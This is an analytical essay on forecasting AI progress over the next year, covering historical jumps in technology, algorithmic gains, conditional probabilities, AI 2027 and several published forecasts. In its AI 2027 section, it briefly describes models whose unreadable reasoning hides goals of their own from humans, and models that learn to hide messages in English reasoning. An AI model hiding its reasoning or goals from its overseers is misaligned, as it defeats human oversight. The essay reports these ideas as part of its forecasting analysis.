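Another commenter, a former olympiad silver medalist who had served on the jury of a similar contest, explained his optimism in more detail. He thought existing methods could already solve most geometry problems, worth up to 14 of the 42 points, and that AI would more likely than not solve the easiest combinatorics problems by 2024. A gold medal would then require only one or two problems of medium difficulty. This approach divides a breakthrough into several ordinary steps, each easier to estimate.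 It works best for outcomes with a threshold, because a system can improve steadily for years without a medal and then suddenly win one.

Reasoning models were also a smaller jump in general ability than the FrontierMath score suggests. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that switching to them was equivalent to a tenfold increase in the computing power used for initial training, though the models cost more to run. The computing power used to train notable models had been growing about 4.1-fold a year, so a tenfold gain is worth around 20 months of growth. A gain of that size can easily ruin a one-year forecast even though it would be minor in the history of technology.

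### How often do technologies jump?

In its *Discontinuous progress investigation*, the research group AI Impacts looked for sudden jumps in 38 historical trends, from the height of buildings to the speed of crossing the Atlantic. It measured each jump by how many years the same progress would have taken at the earlier rate. It called a jump "large" if it equaled at least 100 years of progress and "robust" if it clearly departed from the past trend.

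*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports ten events that caused large, robust jumps in progress. The most dramatic was the development of the first nuclear weapons. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from half as powerful as the same weight of TNT to twice as powerful. In 1945, nuclear weapons were around 4,500 times as powerful.

On average, each trend had a 0.1% chance per year of a large, robust jump, but these jumps accounted for about 14% of all progress. A forecaster who always extrapolated the trend would have avoided this kind of miss in almost every year, but would have failed to predict the progress that came from jumps.

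The 0.1% can't simply replace the 20% in the invented example. The researchers picked many of the trends because somebody had suggested they contained a jump, so large jumps are probably rarer in technology as a whole. But the 100-year threshold is far too high for AI forecasts, and the tenfold gain from reasoning models would not come close to it. Neither of the study's two AI trends had a jump of even ten years. AlexNet, the neural network that made image recognition famous in 2012, was only a few years ahead of a short trend. Chess programs improved so smoothly that a result four years ahead of the trend in 2008 stands out on the chart. Yet a forecaster looking one year ahead would be badly wrong if a result arrived four years early.

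Some of the historical jumps were predictable. Ships held the speed record for crossing the Atlantic until 1919, when the first non-stop flight was about four times as fast. Airplanes had been getting faster for years, but this didn't affect the record because none could fly far enough. Similarly, Grace argues that observers could have foreseen the intercontinental missile's effect on the speed of weapons delivery. Rockets were improving faster than airplanes, and a missile has to travel extremely fast to cross an ocean at all. In both cases, the useful trend was the progress of a technology still too limited to hold the record.

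Other jumps gave much less warning. Superconductors are materials that conduct electricity without resistance at low temperatures. Physicists thought their theory ruled out superconductivity above about 30 kelvin, but in 1987 a new material superconducted at more than 90. Extrapolation would have missed this jump, and expert knowledge would have made a forecaster more confident in the wrong answer.

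A jump should also make forecasters doubt the old growth rate. Fifteen of the 38 trends had at least one sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of those 15, a change coincided with a jump. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking. AI progress since 2024 seems to fit the pattern. METR's time horizons have doubled much faster than before, and Epoch AI found that the best score on its Capabilities Index rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. Reasoning models arrived during this period, but so did larger budgets and other improvements, so the timing doesn't show how much reasoning models contributed. Forecasters who treated o3 as a single step and then assumed a return to the old growth rate would have predicted too little progress.

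### A few large changes or many small ones?

Next year's total AI progress should be fairly predictable if it comes from hundreds of small improvements, even if no single improvement is. The total is harder to predict if progress comes from a few large improvements, because much of it then depends on whether one arrives that year.

An earlier study estimated that between 2012 and 2023, better methods cut the computing power needed to train a language model to a given level of performance by a factor of 22,000. To find out where this gain came from, Gundlach and colleagues took a small modern model, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more computing power the model needed to reach the same accuracy. Most changes reduced the computing power needed by less than a factor of two. All the tested changes together reduced it by a factor of 7.9, less than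 the 21.7 expected from multiplying their separate effects, because the improvements partly overlap.

They then compared the transformer with the LSTM, the older neural-network design that it replaced. At an easy accuracy target, the transformer needed 7.9 times less computing power, and at a harder one 29 times less. Its advantage grows with the size of the training run. When they extended this pattern to the training budgets of 2023, they got the following breakdown:

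| Source of the gain | Factor |
|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352 |
| Better balance between model size and amount of training data | 3.7 |
| Other changes | 2.6 |
| All together | about 3,360 |

Because the factors multiply, the fair way to measure each change's share of the gain is by logarithms. Measured this way, the first two changes account for 88% of the gain, and the transformer alone for 72%. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that progress comes more in jumps than smooth exponential trends suggest.

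Much of the benefit of the transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017, arrived gradually as companies spent more on computing power. Its estimated advantage over the LSTM was about 77-fold at 2017 budgets and 352-fold at 2023 budgets. A sudden change in design can therefore produce a smooth trend in results, and forecasters could do well by extrapolating that trend without knowing its cause.

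The next large change is hard to spot early because a method that needs a huge training run to show its advantage may look mediocre in a small experiment. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* notes that some advances even hurt performance at small scales. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) adds that developers have to adapt new methods to existing hardware and software before they can use them widely. It describes sudden, broad improvements as rare but possible, and hard to predict by extrapolating past trends. These delays make one-year forecasts slightly easier, because a new idea may not have time to change next year's scores.

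There are good reasons to doubt the exact figure of 88%. The largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters, tiny by the standards of 2023. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that an earlier version of the analysis extrapolated its results across a roughly 100,000-fold range. The experiments also leave out reasoning models and better training data.

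Better data may account for much of the progress in pretraining. For *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (September 2026), Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han trained small models using combinations of model designs and text collections from 2019 to 2025. Over that period, better data raised efficiency 12-fold, or 51% a year, and better model designs raised it 3.7-fold, or 24% a year.

The transformer may still have had a large effect, since the oldest design in the experiment, GPT-2, was already a transformer. The result suggests that between architectural changes, much of the progress comes from steady work on collecting and filtering text, which can be forecast well from trend lines. But these models were small too, and Patel and Han think data quality may matter less for large ones. Most of their text collections were also selected from the same web archive, so developers can't keep making progress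 forever by selecting better text from it.

The link between better methods and larger budgets may not be permanent either. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that researchers found methods suited to huge training runs because companies kept enlarging those runs. If computing power stopped growing, researchers might look for methods that work well at a fixed size. A forecaster who assumed that a halt in spending would also end algorithmic progress could be too pessimistic.

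The available estimates leave a wide range for the coming year. In an Epoch AI newsletter article on software progress, the author's personal best guess is that improvements in software, including data, cut the computing power needed for a given ability by a factor of ten each year, with an 80% range from two to 50. The author also notes that AI improved over the past year without much growth in training budgets. That is easier to explain by better data than by methods whose benefits depend on scale.

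Gundlach and colleagues' first version put the share of the two large changes at 91%. One commenter on *Linkpost on the origins of algorithmic progress in AI* took this as evidence that software alone could not bring very rapid progress. Another replied that if two changes did so much, nobody knows what a third would do.

Two large changes are too few to give a precise base rate. If large changes arrive at random, two in the 11 years from 2012 to 2023 imply a chance of about 17% per year, with a 95% interval from 2% to 48%. If reasoning models count as a third, three in the 13 years from 2012 to 2025 imply 21%, with an interval from 5% to 49%. Even these ranges are too narrow, because they leave out uncertainty about which changes count as large.

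## How can one tell whether a scenario depends on a single architectural change?

A scenario depends on an architectural change if it is much less likely without that change. A forecaster can check this by estimating the scenario's probability with and without the change. Some well-known predictions depend on a new model design for only part of what they describe, while others depend on a new ability that might not require a new design.

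### Four sources of progress

AI systems can improve for four reasons, and only the last one in this table is an architectural change.

| Source of progress | Example |
|---|---|
| More computing power | A company trains the same kind of model on ten times as many chips |
| New training methods | Developers reward a model for reasoning that leads to correct answers |
| Better tools around the model | A programmer gives an agent a file editor and a place to keep notes |
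| A new model design | Developers replace some of a transformer's layers with layers that work differently |

People tend to call any large improvement a breakthrough, whatever its cause. Reasoning models, for example, came mainly from new training methods and more computing power, though they seemed like a new kind of AI.

Even careful forecasters group new architectures with other algorithmic improvements. *AI 2027*, which Manuel reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum, divides AI progress into computing power and algorithms. It counts both better training methods and "paradigm shifts", such as the move from game-playing systems to language models, as algorithmic progress. If a forecast assumes that algorithms will keep improving at their usual rate, readers can't tell whether it depends on a new architecture.

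### Estimating the probability twice

Let *Y* be the scenario, *A* the architectural change and *q* the probability that *A* happens within the year. Then

$$P(Y) = q\,P(Y \mid A) + (1-q)\,P(Y \mid \text{not } A),$$

where the vertical bar means "given".

I will use 15% for *q*. The previous section's rough estimates for large technical changes of any kind were 17% and 21% a year. Only one of the changes used to make those estimates, the transformer, was a new model design, so 15% is probably too high.

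Here are two predictions for next year, with invented numbers. One is that an AI system will learn an office job over several months as well as a new employee would. The other is that AI companies' combined revenue will double.

| | Learns an office job | Revenue doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Probability with the new design | 60% | 75% |
| Probability without it | 2% | 65% |
| Overall, if the design has a 15% chance | 11% | 67% |
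| Overall, if the design has a 7.5% chance | 6% | 66% |

For the office job, 0.15 × 0.60 + 0.85 × 0.02 is about 0.11, and halving the chance of the new design lowers the result to about 0.06. For revenue, 0.15 × 0.75 + 0.85 × 0.65 is about 0.67, and halving the chance lowers it by less than one percentage point. The new design would help both, but only the office-job prediction depends heavily on it. People who disagree about the office job should therefore probably argue about how likely the design is, while a disagreement about revenue is more likely to come from something else, such as prices or budgets.

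We can also calculate how likely it is that the new design arrived, given that the prediction came true. This probability is 84% for the office job (0.09/0.107). For revenue it is 17%, hardly more than the initial 15% (*q*). The comparison with *q* matters because a story can feature a breakthrough prominently without depending on it. If a new design were 90% likely anyway, it would appear in about 90% of the futures in which revenue doubled, even if it had no effect on revenue.

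The two conditional probabilities can differ even if the change doesn't cause the outcome. Suppose investment next year is equally likely to be high or low. If it is high, a new design has a 25% chance of arriving and the scenario has an 80% chance of happening. If it is low, the chances are 5% and 20%. Suppose also that the design makes no difference to the scenario. Someone who learns only that the design has arrived should raise their probability of the scenario from 50% to 70%, because the design is more likely to arrive when investment is high. If they learn instead that it hasn't arrived, they should lower their probability from 50% to 46%. To find out whether the scenario needs the design, a forecaster should ask how likely the scenario would be with the same investment if developers couldn't use the design.

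### Conditional questions and trees

Forecasting platforms turn the two probabilities into a pair of questions, one on whether *Y* will happen if *A* does and one on whether *Y* will happen if *A* doesn't. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) has four such pairs, all about whether AI will reduce the human population below 5,000 before 2100. Only one question in each pair can be scored, because *A* either happens or doesn't. If a new design has a 15% chance of appearing, there is an 85% chance that nobody will be able to check a forecast of its effects.

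The pairs come from *Conditional Trees*, a Forecasting Research Institute study by McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) that tested diagrams linking several conditions to one final outcome. In the study's illustration, learning that someone has had a vaccine halves their estimated risk of catching a disease, and then learning that they have been near an infected person multiplies it by 3.5. A starting risk of 10% falls to 5% and then rises to 17.5%.

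To build such trees for AI, the researchers interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about the risk of human extinction from AI by 2100. They asked each person which earlier events, among those with at least a 10% chance of happening, would most change their estimate. They then wrote 75 precise questions based on the answers. Eight superforecasters estimated how likely each event was and how much it would change their forecast of the extinction risk.

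These numbers show how informative a question is. An event that would change everything but almost certainly won't happen scores low, and so does a likely event that would change nothing. One simple version of the measure uses the Brier score:

$$\text{share of uncertainty removed} = \frac{q(1-q)\,d^2}{P(Y)\,(1-P(Y))}$$

Here *d* is the difference between the two conditional probabilities. The denominator is the Brier score a forecaster should expect without knowing whether *A* happened, and the numerator is the expected improvement from finding out. In the invented examples, learning whether the new design arrived would remove about 45% of the uncertainty about the office job but less than 1% of the uncertainty about revenue.

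McCaslin and colleagues used a similar percentage to compare 13 of their questions with the ten most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. Nine of the 13 scored higher than all ten. Among questions due by 2030, theirs were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. Their best question, about AI causing large-scale deaths without an effective response, removed 6.3% of the uncertainty about extinction, compared with 0.28% for the best popular question. Even 6.3% is small, so these superforecasters' views did not depend heavily on any single event.

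The study had only eight forecasters, and some of their answers were snap judgments made in a minute or less. Many of the probabilities were very low, and people estimate low probabilities badly. In a 2023 survey by the same institute, the median estimate for human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered in percentages, but 1 in 15 million when they answered in odds and saw examples such as the risk of a lightning strike. The dependence test is sensitive to such errors. If the chance that the office-job prediction comes true without the new design is 10% instead of 2%, the overall probability rises from 11% to 17.5%, and ruling out the design lowers it only to 10%.

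Conditional questions can also show why people disagree. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* describes asking people for many conditional forecasts of the same outcome and comparing which conditions matter to whom. Two forecasters may both give the office-job prediction 11%, one because they think the outcome depends on the new design and the other because they think the design makes no difference. If the design arrives, the first will move to 60% and the second will stay at 11%. The institute found such differences between people who are worried about AI and people who aren't. According to *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, worried participants would learn most from questions about whether researchers can align AI with human goals, while sceptics would learn most from the development of lethal technologies and from real demonstrations of harmful AI.

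### The breakthroughs in AI 2027

In *AI 2027*, thousands of AI researchers help the fictional company OpenBrain make two large advances in March 2027. These advances produce Agent-3, which writes code better than any human.

One advance is "neuralese", an architectural change that would let a model feed its internal state back into its earlier layers. Today's reasoning models think by writing text, so whatever a model works out in its later layers can reach its earlier layers only through the tokens it writes. Each token carries about 17 bits if the vocabulary has 100,000 entries. The internal state is a list of several thousand numbers, which could carry over 1,000 times as much information.

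The other advance, iterated distillation and amplification, is a training method. Developers let a model think for longer or consult copies of itself, which gives better answers but takes more computation. They then train a new model to produce those answers directly, and repeat the process.

The story says that these advances led to the superhuman coder, but the forecast behind its date uses a trend line. In the version Manuel reposted, the 80% time horizon starts at 30 minutes and has to reach a bit over a year. The first doubling takes four months, and each later one takes 15% less time than the one before. A working year is about 2,000 hours, or 4,000 times 30 minutes, which takes 12 doublings:

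$$4 \times \frac{1 - 0.85^{12}}{1 - 0.85} \approx 23 \text{ months}$$

The scenario came out in April 2025, and 23 months from then is March 2027. If every doubling took four months, the date would be April 2029, so assuming that doublings speed up makes the date about two years earlier. The three reasons given for this assumption are that people seem to find the step from one-month to two-month tasks easier than the step from one day to two, that AI will help with AI research, and that progress since 2024 had been faster than before. None of these reasons requires neuralese in particular, though AI can speed up research only if there are still improvements to find.

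Eli Lifland's account supports this reading. He told Filan that the team finished the date forecasts fairly late and used them mainly to explain its reasoning, because moving the story by a year would have been a lot of work. Kokotajlo's original intuition relied on training rather than a new design. He thought models were already very good at most things other than long tasks, and that companies mainly needed to train them for those.

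Lifland also explained why a realistic scenario should include some unlikely events. If each month has a 3% chance of a very surprising event, a writer who always picks the most likely course will never include one, even though the chance of at least one over two years is about 52%. Neuralese in March 2027 may be one of these events.

The plot of AI 2027 depends on neuralese more than the dates do. In the story, humans can no longer read the models' reasoning, so they have trouble noticing that the models have developed goals of their own. AI 2027 includes the caveat that the story would be quite different and more optimistic if the first systems to automate AI research still think in mostly honest English. But it also describes two possible substitutes for neuralese. Developers might train models to think in an efficient artificial language, or train them to make their English reasoning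 look good, in which case the models could learn to hide messages in it. Both could come from training alone, so even the plot could work without a new architecture.

According to the scenario, no leading company was known to use neuralese in its best models at the time of publication. It gave inefficient training as the main obstacle. An ordinary model can learn to predict all the words of a sentence at once during training, but one with neuralese has to process them one at a time. The scenario forecast that research would reduce this problem enough by April 2027, so the prediction isn't due yet.

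### Learning on the job

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel suggests that the missing ingredient is instead continual learning, the ability to get better at a job by doing it, as a human employee does. A language model can use what is in its current conversation, but it keeps nothing afterwards unless someone saves notes or trains it again. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* compares this to a form of amnesia.

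Patel based his argument partly on experience. He wrote on the Dwarkesh Podcast website (2025) that he had probably spent over a hundred hours trying to build small language-model tools to help produce his show. He concluded that big companies had not transformed their work with AI because the models lacked basic abilities, not because managers were old-fashioned.

By December 2025 Patel had turned this into a dilemma, quoted in *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025). AI companies were paying for specialized training in skills such as using a browser or Excel. He argued that this training is pointless if models will soon learn on the job by themselves, and that human-level AI is not imminent if they won't. In terms of the test, he thinks *P*(*Y* | not *A*) is close to zero when *Y* is human-level AI and *A* is continual learning, so *P*(*Y*) can't be much higher than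 *P*(*A*). He also wrote for the Dwarkesh Podcast that human-level continual learning might take another five to ten years. Together, these views imply a very low probability of human-level AI within one year.

I think this is a coherent case that the scenario depends on an ability, but any of the four sources of progress might supply it. *Prosaic Continual Learning* argues that longer contexts and better memory can replace changes to a model's weights for most practical purposes. That would require better tools and perhaps new training, but no new architecture. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* suggests instead that methods for changing the weights may be closer than people assume. One difficulty is that models often lose old knowledge when trained on new material.

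Patel expects continual learning to improve gradually. He compares it with the ability to learn from examples in a prompt, which GPT-3 had in 2020 but which was still improving years later. He predicted that AI companies would probably release something in 2026 that they called continual learning, and that it would be real progress but well short of human ability. If he is right, a yes/no condition is too crude, and a forecaster would have to estimate how likely the scenario is at several levels of the ability, such as when an agent can remember a week of work and when it can remember a year of it.

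Some people at Anthropic were more optimistic. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Dario Amodei thought the problem might be easier than it seemed, and that his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted it would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026. The forecast period ends this month, but there is no agreed standard for what counts as a solution. Some might accept an agent that keeps good notes, while others might require a model that changes its own weights.

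The choice of *Y* matters as much as the choice of *A*. Annualized revenue at the three leading AI companies grew almost fivefold in 2025, even though models, by Patel's account, still couldn't learn on the job. Benchmark scores also rose without that ability. *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* makes the related objection that once someone works out how to get AI to do a task, that task is solved. A company could automate a lot of work this way, one task at a time, with agents that never learn anything by themselves. This would be slower and more expensive than using agents that learn as people do, but it might be enough to produce the outcome a one-year forecast predicts.

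### LeCun's objection to language models

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, goes further than Patel. The French magazine Alliancy reported in September 2026 that he considers large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. In his view, *A* is a different kind of AI, and the probability of reaching human-level intelligence without it is essentially zero.

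Someone could accept all of this and still expect rapid progress next year. LeCun's claim is about whether language models can reach a distant goal, and it doesn't imply that they will stop improving at programming or that companies will stop paying for them. It would be strong evidence against a forecast of human-level AI in 2027, but hardly any evidence against a forecast that revenue will double.

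A forecaster who finds LeCun persuasive also shouldn't put zero into the formula. Suppose they think he has an 80% chance of being right, and that if he is wrong, language models have a 30% chance of reaching human level within some period. Their probability of human-level AI without a new kind of AI is then 0.2 × 0.3, or 6%. If they give a new kind of AI a 5% chance of arriving and reaching human level in that period, roughly half of their total probability comes from the possibility that LeCun is wrong.

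LeCun is also not quite objecting to the transformer itself. Developers can build language models without transformers and use transformers for things other than language. A new design could therefore replace the transformer without answering his objection, and a system that answered it might still contain transformers.

### The bet on transformers

Two researchers have bet on whether AI architecture will change. According to Manifold's *Is attention all you need?*, Jonathan Frankle, then a professor at Harvard, bet that a "Transformer-like" model would still have the best results on most language benchmarks on January 1, 2027, and Sasha Rush of Cornell Tech bet against him.

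Rush explained his side in an October 2022 interview (Potts, 2022, *Podcast episode*). While preparing a talk on how transformers had changed in five years, he had concluded that nothing important had changed in their core structure and that the progress had come from data and training. He was interested in an alternative called S4, and he wanted to believe that a small lab could still invent something radically different.

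Rush nevertheless expected to lose the bet. A company that trains a very large model has to plan years ahead, gather computing power and build the systems, so it won't want to risk an unproven design. Chip makers then adapt their hardware to transformers, which makes alternatives even less attractive. Rush said the bet was as much about the sociology of science as about language processing.

These were good reasons for a low *q*, but the design of language models has changed more than Rush expected. Raschka's *Hybrid attention* explains the main new type, the hybrid model. A transformer's attention mechanism compares every token in a text with the others, so doubling the length of the text roughly quadruples the computation attention needs. A hybrid model replaces most of its attention layers with recurrent layers, which carry a fixed-size summary from one token to the next. The remaining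 attention layers can still look up individual tokens.

Several developers of open models now use hybrids, including Alibaba's Qwen team, Nvidia and IBM. *Olmo Hybrid and future LLM architectures*, a post in the newsletter Interconnects by someone who works on the Olmo models, describes a fairly clean comparison. Apart from its architecture, Olmo Hybrid is almost identical to an earlier transformer with 7 billion parameters, and its initial training was about twice as efficient. After later training, the hybrid did better on knowledge but worse on long reasoning, and immature software made it slower to run. The type of recurrent layer also mattered, since hybrids with an older type did worse than the plain transformer in the same experiments.

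By June 2026, Ai2's *Which tokens does a hybrid model predict better?* reported that hybrids could match or beat transformers on standard benchmarks. Ai2 develops Olmo, so it isn't neutral. Models without attention are less likely to replace the transformer. *Debunking claims about subquadratic attention* argues that they do well at small and medium sizes but seem to fall behind at the largest. Its author knew of no leading model that used either of two of the best-known recurrent designs outside a hybrid.

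The outcome of the bet therefore depends mostly on whether a hybrid is "Transformer-like". Rush and Frankle left some cases open. When Potts asked about diffusion models, which generate text or images by gradually removing noise, Rush said he would have to discuss it with Frankle. According to a trader on Manifold, Rush counts mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parts for each token, as transformers if the parts are transformers. Another trader thought hybrids should count too, but that isn't a ruling by either bettor.

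This ambiguity may explain some very different forecasts. In November 2025, 19 forecasters on Metaculus' *Will transformer models be the state-of-the-art on most natural language processing benchmarks* (2024) put the probability at 98%. In April 2026, traders on Manifold, who use play money, put it at 64%. Interconnects guessed there was about an even chance that at least one of the three leading closed models was a hybrid. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the best model is a hybrid, and that Frankle is 99% likely to win if it isn't. If hybrids have a 90% chance of counting as transformers, his overall chance is about 95%. If they have only a 30% chance, it is about 65%, so two people who agree about the technology could still be 30 points apart.

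The bet ends in less than a month, and Frankle is the favorite. It may not resolve cleanly, though, because companies don't usually publish the designs of their best models. A small Manifold market, *Significant advancement in frontier AI model architecture by 2027?*, defines architectural change more precisely. A model counts if it significantly combines a transformer with other components, but a mixture of experts doesn't count. The model must also be much better than earlier ones in some important respect. The market had three traders in August 2025, so its price of 46% means very little. Under its rules, though, a hybrid could count as an architectural change even if the same model counted as a transformer in the Rush–Frankle bet.

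Hybrids also show that an architectural change can happen without making much difference to a one-year forecast. The best guess in the Epoch AI newsletter discussed in the previous section was that software becomes ten times as efficient each year. At that rate, a twofold gain in efficiency equals about three and a half months of progress. A forecaster might reasonably have thought such a change very likely and still given a particular benchmark score almost the same probability with or without it.

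### What a trend line takes for granted

A forecast that extends a trend can depend on a new invention without naming one, because earlier inventions helped produce the trend. For example, a line through METR's time horizons since 2024 includes the gains from reasoning models, so extending it for another year assumes either that those gains will continue or that something else will replace them.

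*AI 2027* attributes about half of AI progress to better algorithms. Suppose algorithmic progress stopped, computing power kept growing, and AI improved half as fast as a result. A time horizon that had been doubling every four months would then double every eight, so over a year it would grow from five hours to 14 instead of 40. A forecast of 40 hours therefore depends heavily on algorithmic progress, even if the forecaster only extrapolated the past trend.

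A scenario may depend very little on any one innovation, even if it needs at least one of several to arrive. Suppose five possible advances each have an independent 15% chance of arriving within the year, and an outcome has a 60% chance if at least one arrives and a 2% chance if none does. The outcome's overall probability is 34%. Ruling out one advance lowers this to 30%, while ruling out all five lowers it to 2%. A critic therefore has to specify which advances are being ruled out, because showing that a forecast fails without any new ideas does not show that it fails without neuralese.

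The five advances would give less protection if they shared an obstacle. For example, if they all needed much larger training runs, a shortage of chips could stop all five.

Forecasts for the next year also depend less on architectural changes than longer ones do, because new ideas take time to reach finished models, as described in the previous section. Sustaining the trend for ten years requires many inventions that nobody has thought of yet, but only some of them have to be new model designs.

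### Misreading the panel's scenarios

The test starts with *P*(*Y*), which is easy to confuse with another number. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute showed its expert panel three scenarios for AI at the end of 2030, describing slow, moderate and rapid progress. It then reported that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance and the slow one a 28% chance.

The institute had asked panelists what percentage of the panel would, in 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. That percentage is different from the probability that a scenario wins the vote. Imagine two experts who both answer 23% for the rapid scenario. One thinks there is a 23% chance of progress so fast that the whole panel will choose it, and that otherwise nobody will. The other is certain that the panel will be divided and that 23% of its members will choose it. The first expert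 gives the rapid scenario a 23% chance of winning the vote, and the second gives it practically none. Similarly, a candidate expected to get 55% of the vote in an election may have a 90% chance of winning.

The institute asked in this way because a future vote gives it an outcome to score, so it can reward accurate answers on a subject that is otherwise hard to judge. After critics pointed out the problem, it changed the report in December 2025 to describe the figures as expected shares of the panel.

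The label "slow" caused another dispute. In the slow scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots in some homes can make coffee and load the dishwasher. One critic considered this close to human-level AI and objected that panelists who expected less progress had no option to choose. A researcher at the institute replied that "slow", as the "best match", also covers worlds with less progress, and that some people thought the slow scenario had already arrived. A 28% share for "slow" therefore doesn't mean a 28% chance that those robots will exist.

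The same is true of the rapid scenario, in which AI writes prize-worthy novels, outperforms every human programmer and finds new cures for cancer. If these three achievements were independent and each had a 60% chance, all three would happen only 22% of the time. Panelists could still choose "rapid" if only two happened, because it might be the closest of the three scenario descriptions.

None of the descriptions specifies how the models work. To find out whether the rapid scenario depends on a new design, the institute could ask panelists how likely most of them are to choose "rapid" if transformers still dominate in 2030, and how likely if something else has replaced transformers.

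## What do the forecasts for the end of 2026 and for 2027 say?

Most forecasts for the end of 2026 extend existing trends, and several are close to the latest figures. Forecasts for 2027 differ much more, mainly about whether AI will take over AI research. Some prominent forecasters moved their dates forward by years in November, largely because of METR's findings about one company.

### Due on December 31

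The 2026 successor to the AI Digest survey closed on January 25. It covers benchmark scores, revenue, public opinion and how much AI speeds up people's work. The AI Futures Project announced the survey before it closed, so the announcement has no group medians. The table instead uses Ajeya Cotra's January forecasts, published on Planned Obsolescence, and one forecast from the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel.

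| Forecaster | Made | Quantity at the end of 2026 | Median forecast | Latest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | January | Top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index | 169 | at least 166 |
| Cotra | January | Longest 50% time horizon | 24 hours | at least 16 hours (May) |
| Cotra | January | Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $110 billion | $131 billion without xAI |
| Cotra | January | Americans naming technology as the top problem | 2% | 1% (December 2025) |
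| Cotra | January | Optimists about AI minus pessimists | 4 points | 4.4 points (late 2025) |
| Expert panel | April–May | Longest 80% time horizon | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours (May) |

Naam cites a rule of thumb that five points on the index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, correspond to about one doubling of the 80% time horizon.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September, and Jaeho Lee now gives it 166 in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Hong (2026) notes in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra have since moved to the top of the index. At Cotra's rate of 15.5 points a year, going from 166 to 169 takes about ten weeks. A model on the trend line would have reached 169 in mid-November, so Cotra's forecast will probably be close.

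Small revisions to the index matter when a forecast is this close, and one point corresponds to about three and a half weeks of progress. Epoch AI has also switched to a Bayesian model for calculating the index. Barry (2026) says in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* that this gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty. A forecasting question about the index should therefore specify whether later revisions count.

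Cotra also listed five tasks that AI would probably be able to do by the end of the year and five that it probably would not. The first list includes organizing a child's birthday party for about 20 guests and solving the hardest problem at the 2026 mathematical olympiad. The second includes organizing a wedding for 100 and writing from scratch a paper that a top mathematics or theoretical computer science journal could publish. She was about 80% confident in each prediction and expected to get four out of five right on each list. If the predictions were independent, she would have about a one-in-four chance of getting three or fewer right on a given list. Where a task is too expensive to test, she plans to rely on the judgment of friends who know current AI well, so some results will be disputable.

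Her prediction about mathematics papers looks the weakest. In late November, Zvi reported in *AI #196* that Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. The proof is in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. A correct proof would easily merit publication in a top journal. But Alpoge is a person, so whether the AI did it "from scratch" depends on how much he contributed.

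Cotra gave much lower probabilities to more extreme events: 10% that the leading AI company could fire its whole technical staff and slow down by less than 25%, 5% that an AI would beat the top human expert in every field, and 0.5% that there would be an unrecoverable loss of control. The first almost certainly won't happen by December 31. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), said METR concluded this autumn that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

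### The range of forecasts for 2027

In March 2025 Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" by early 2027. Ryan Greenblatt replied later that year in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do.) In *My AI Predictions for 2027*, the programmer Lunt (2025) expected language models to plateau.

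Predictions from this autumn are bolder. The State of AI Report's last prediction for the next twelve months was simply "AGI 2027", according to Jason Lee (2026) in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, an article on the Korean site Prism Agenda. The AI Futures Project now thinks a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027. Roughly, this means a company would choose AI researchers alone over the world's best human researchers without AI. Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, is less confident.

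| Forecaster | Made | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | March 2025 | "Powerful AI" by early 2027 | expected |
| Greenblatt | late 2025 | The same | about 6% |
| Lunt | 2025 | AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027 | no |
| Expert panel | April–May 2026 | AGI | median year 2050, if it arrives before 2100 |
| State of AI Report | October 2026 | AGI in 2027 | yes |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher in 2027 | likely |
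| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | AI that can automate all white-collar work, before 2028 | 35% to 65% |
| Zvi | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher in 2027 | somewhat under 50% |

None of these events has happened yet, so there is no latest value to compare them with.

Part of the disagreement comes from different definitions. The expert panel's AGI has to outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and cost no more than five times as much as human labor. The AI Futures Project's white-collar AI has to beat top experts, which is harder.

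That makes the gap between the two groups larger than it seems from the dates. The panel's median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI will arrive before 2100 and a 25% chance that, if it does, it will arrive by 2039. Multiplying these gives roughly a 20% chance by 2039. The AI Futures Project gives at least a 35% chance that a more capable system will arrive before 2028. The panel answered before METR's report on Anthropic, and its question counts AGI as having arrived only when most panelists agree that it exists, which could take time. Neither point seems likely to explain a difference of more than a decade.

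The State of AI Report doesn't define AGI. It says that when a prediction has several conditions, it grades every condition, not just the easiest, but "AGI 2027" has no conditions to check.

### Anthropic's prediction and Greenblatt's reply

Anthropic described powerful AI as matching or exceeding Nobel Prize winners in most fields. Greenblatt turned this into three abilities:

- It can do AI research with virtually no human help, at least as fast as people would.
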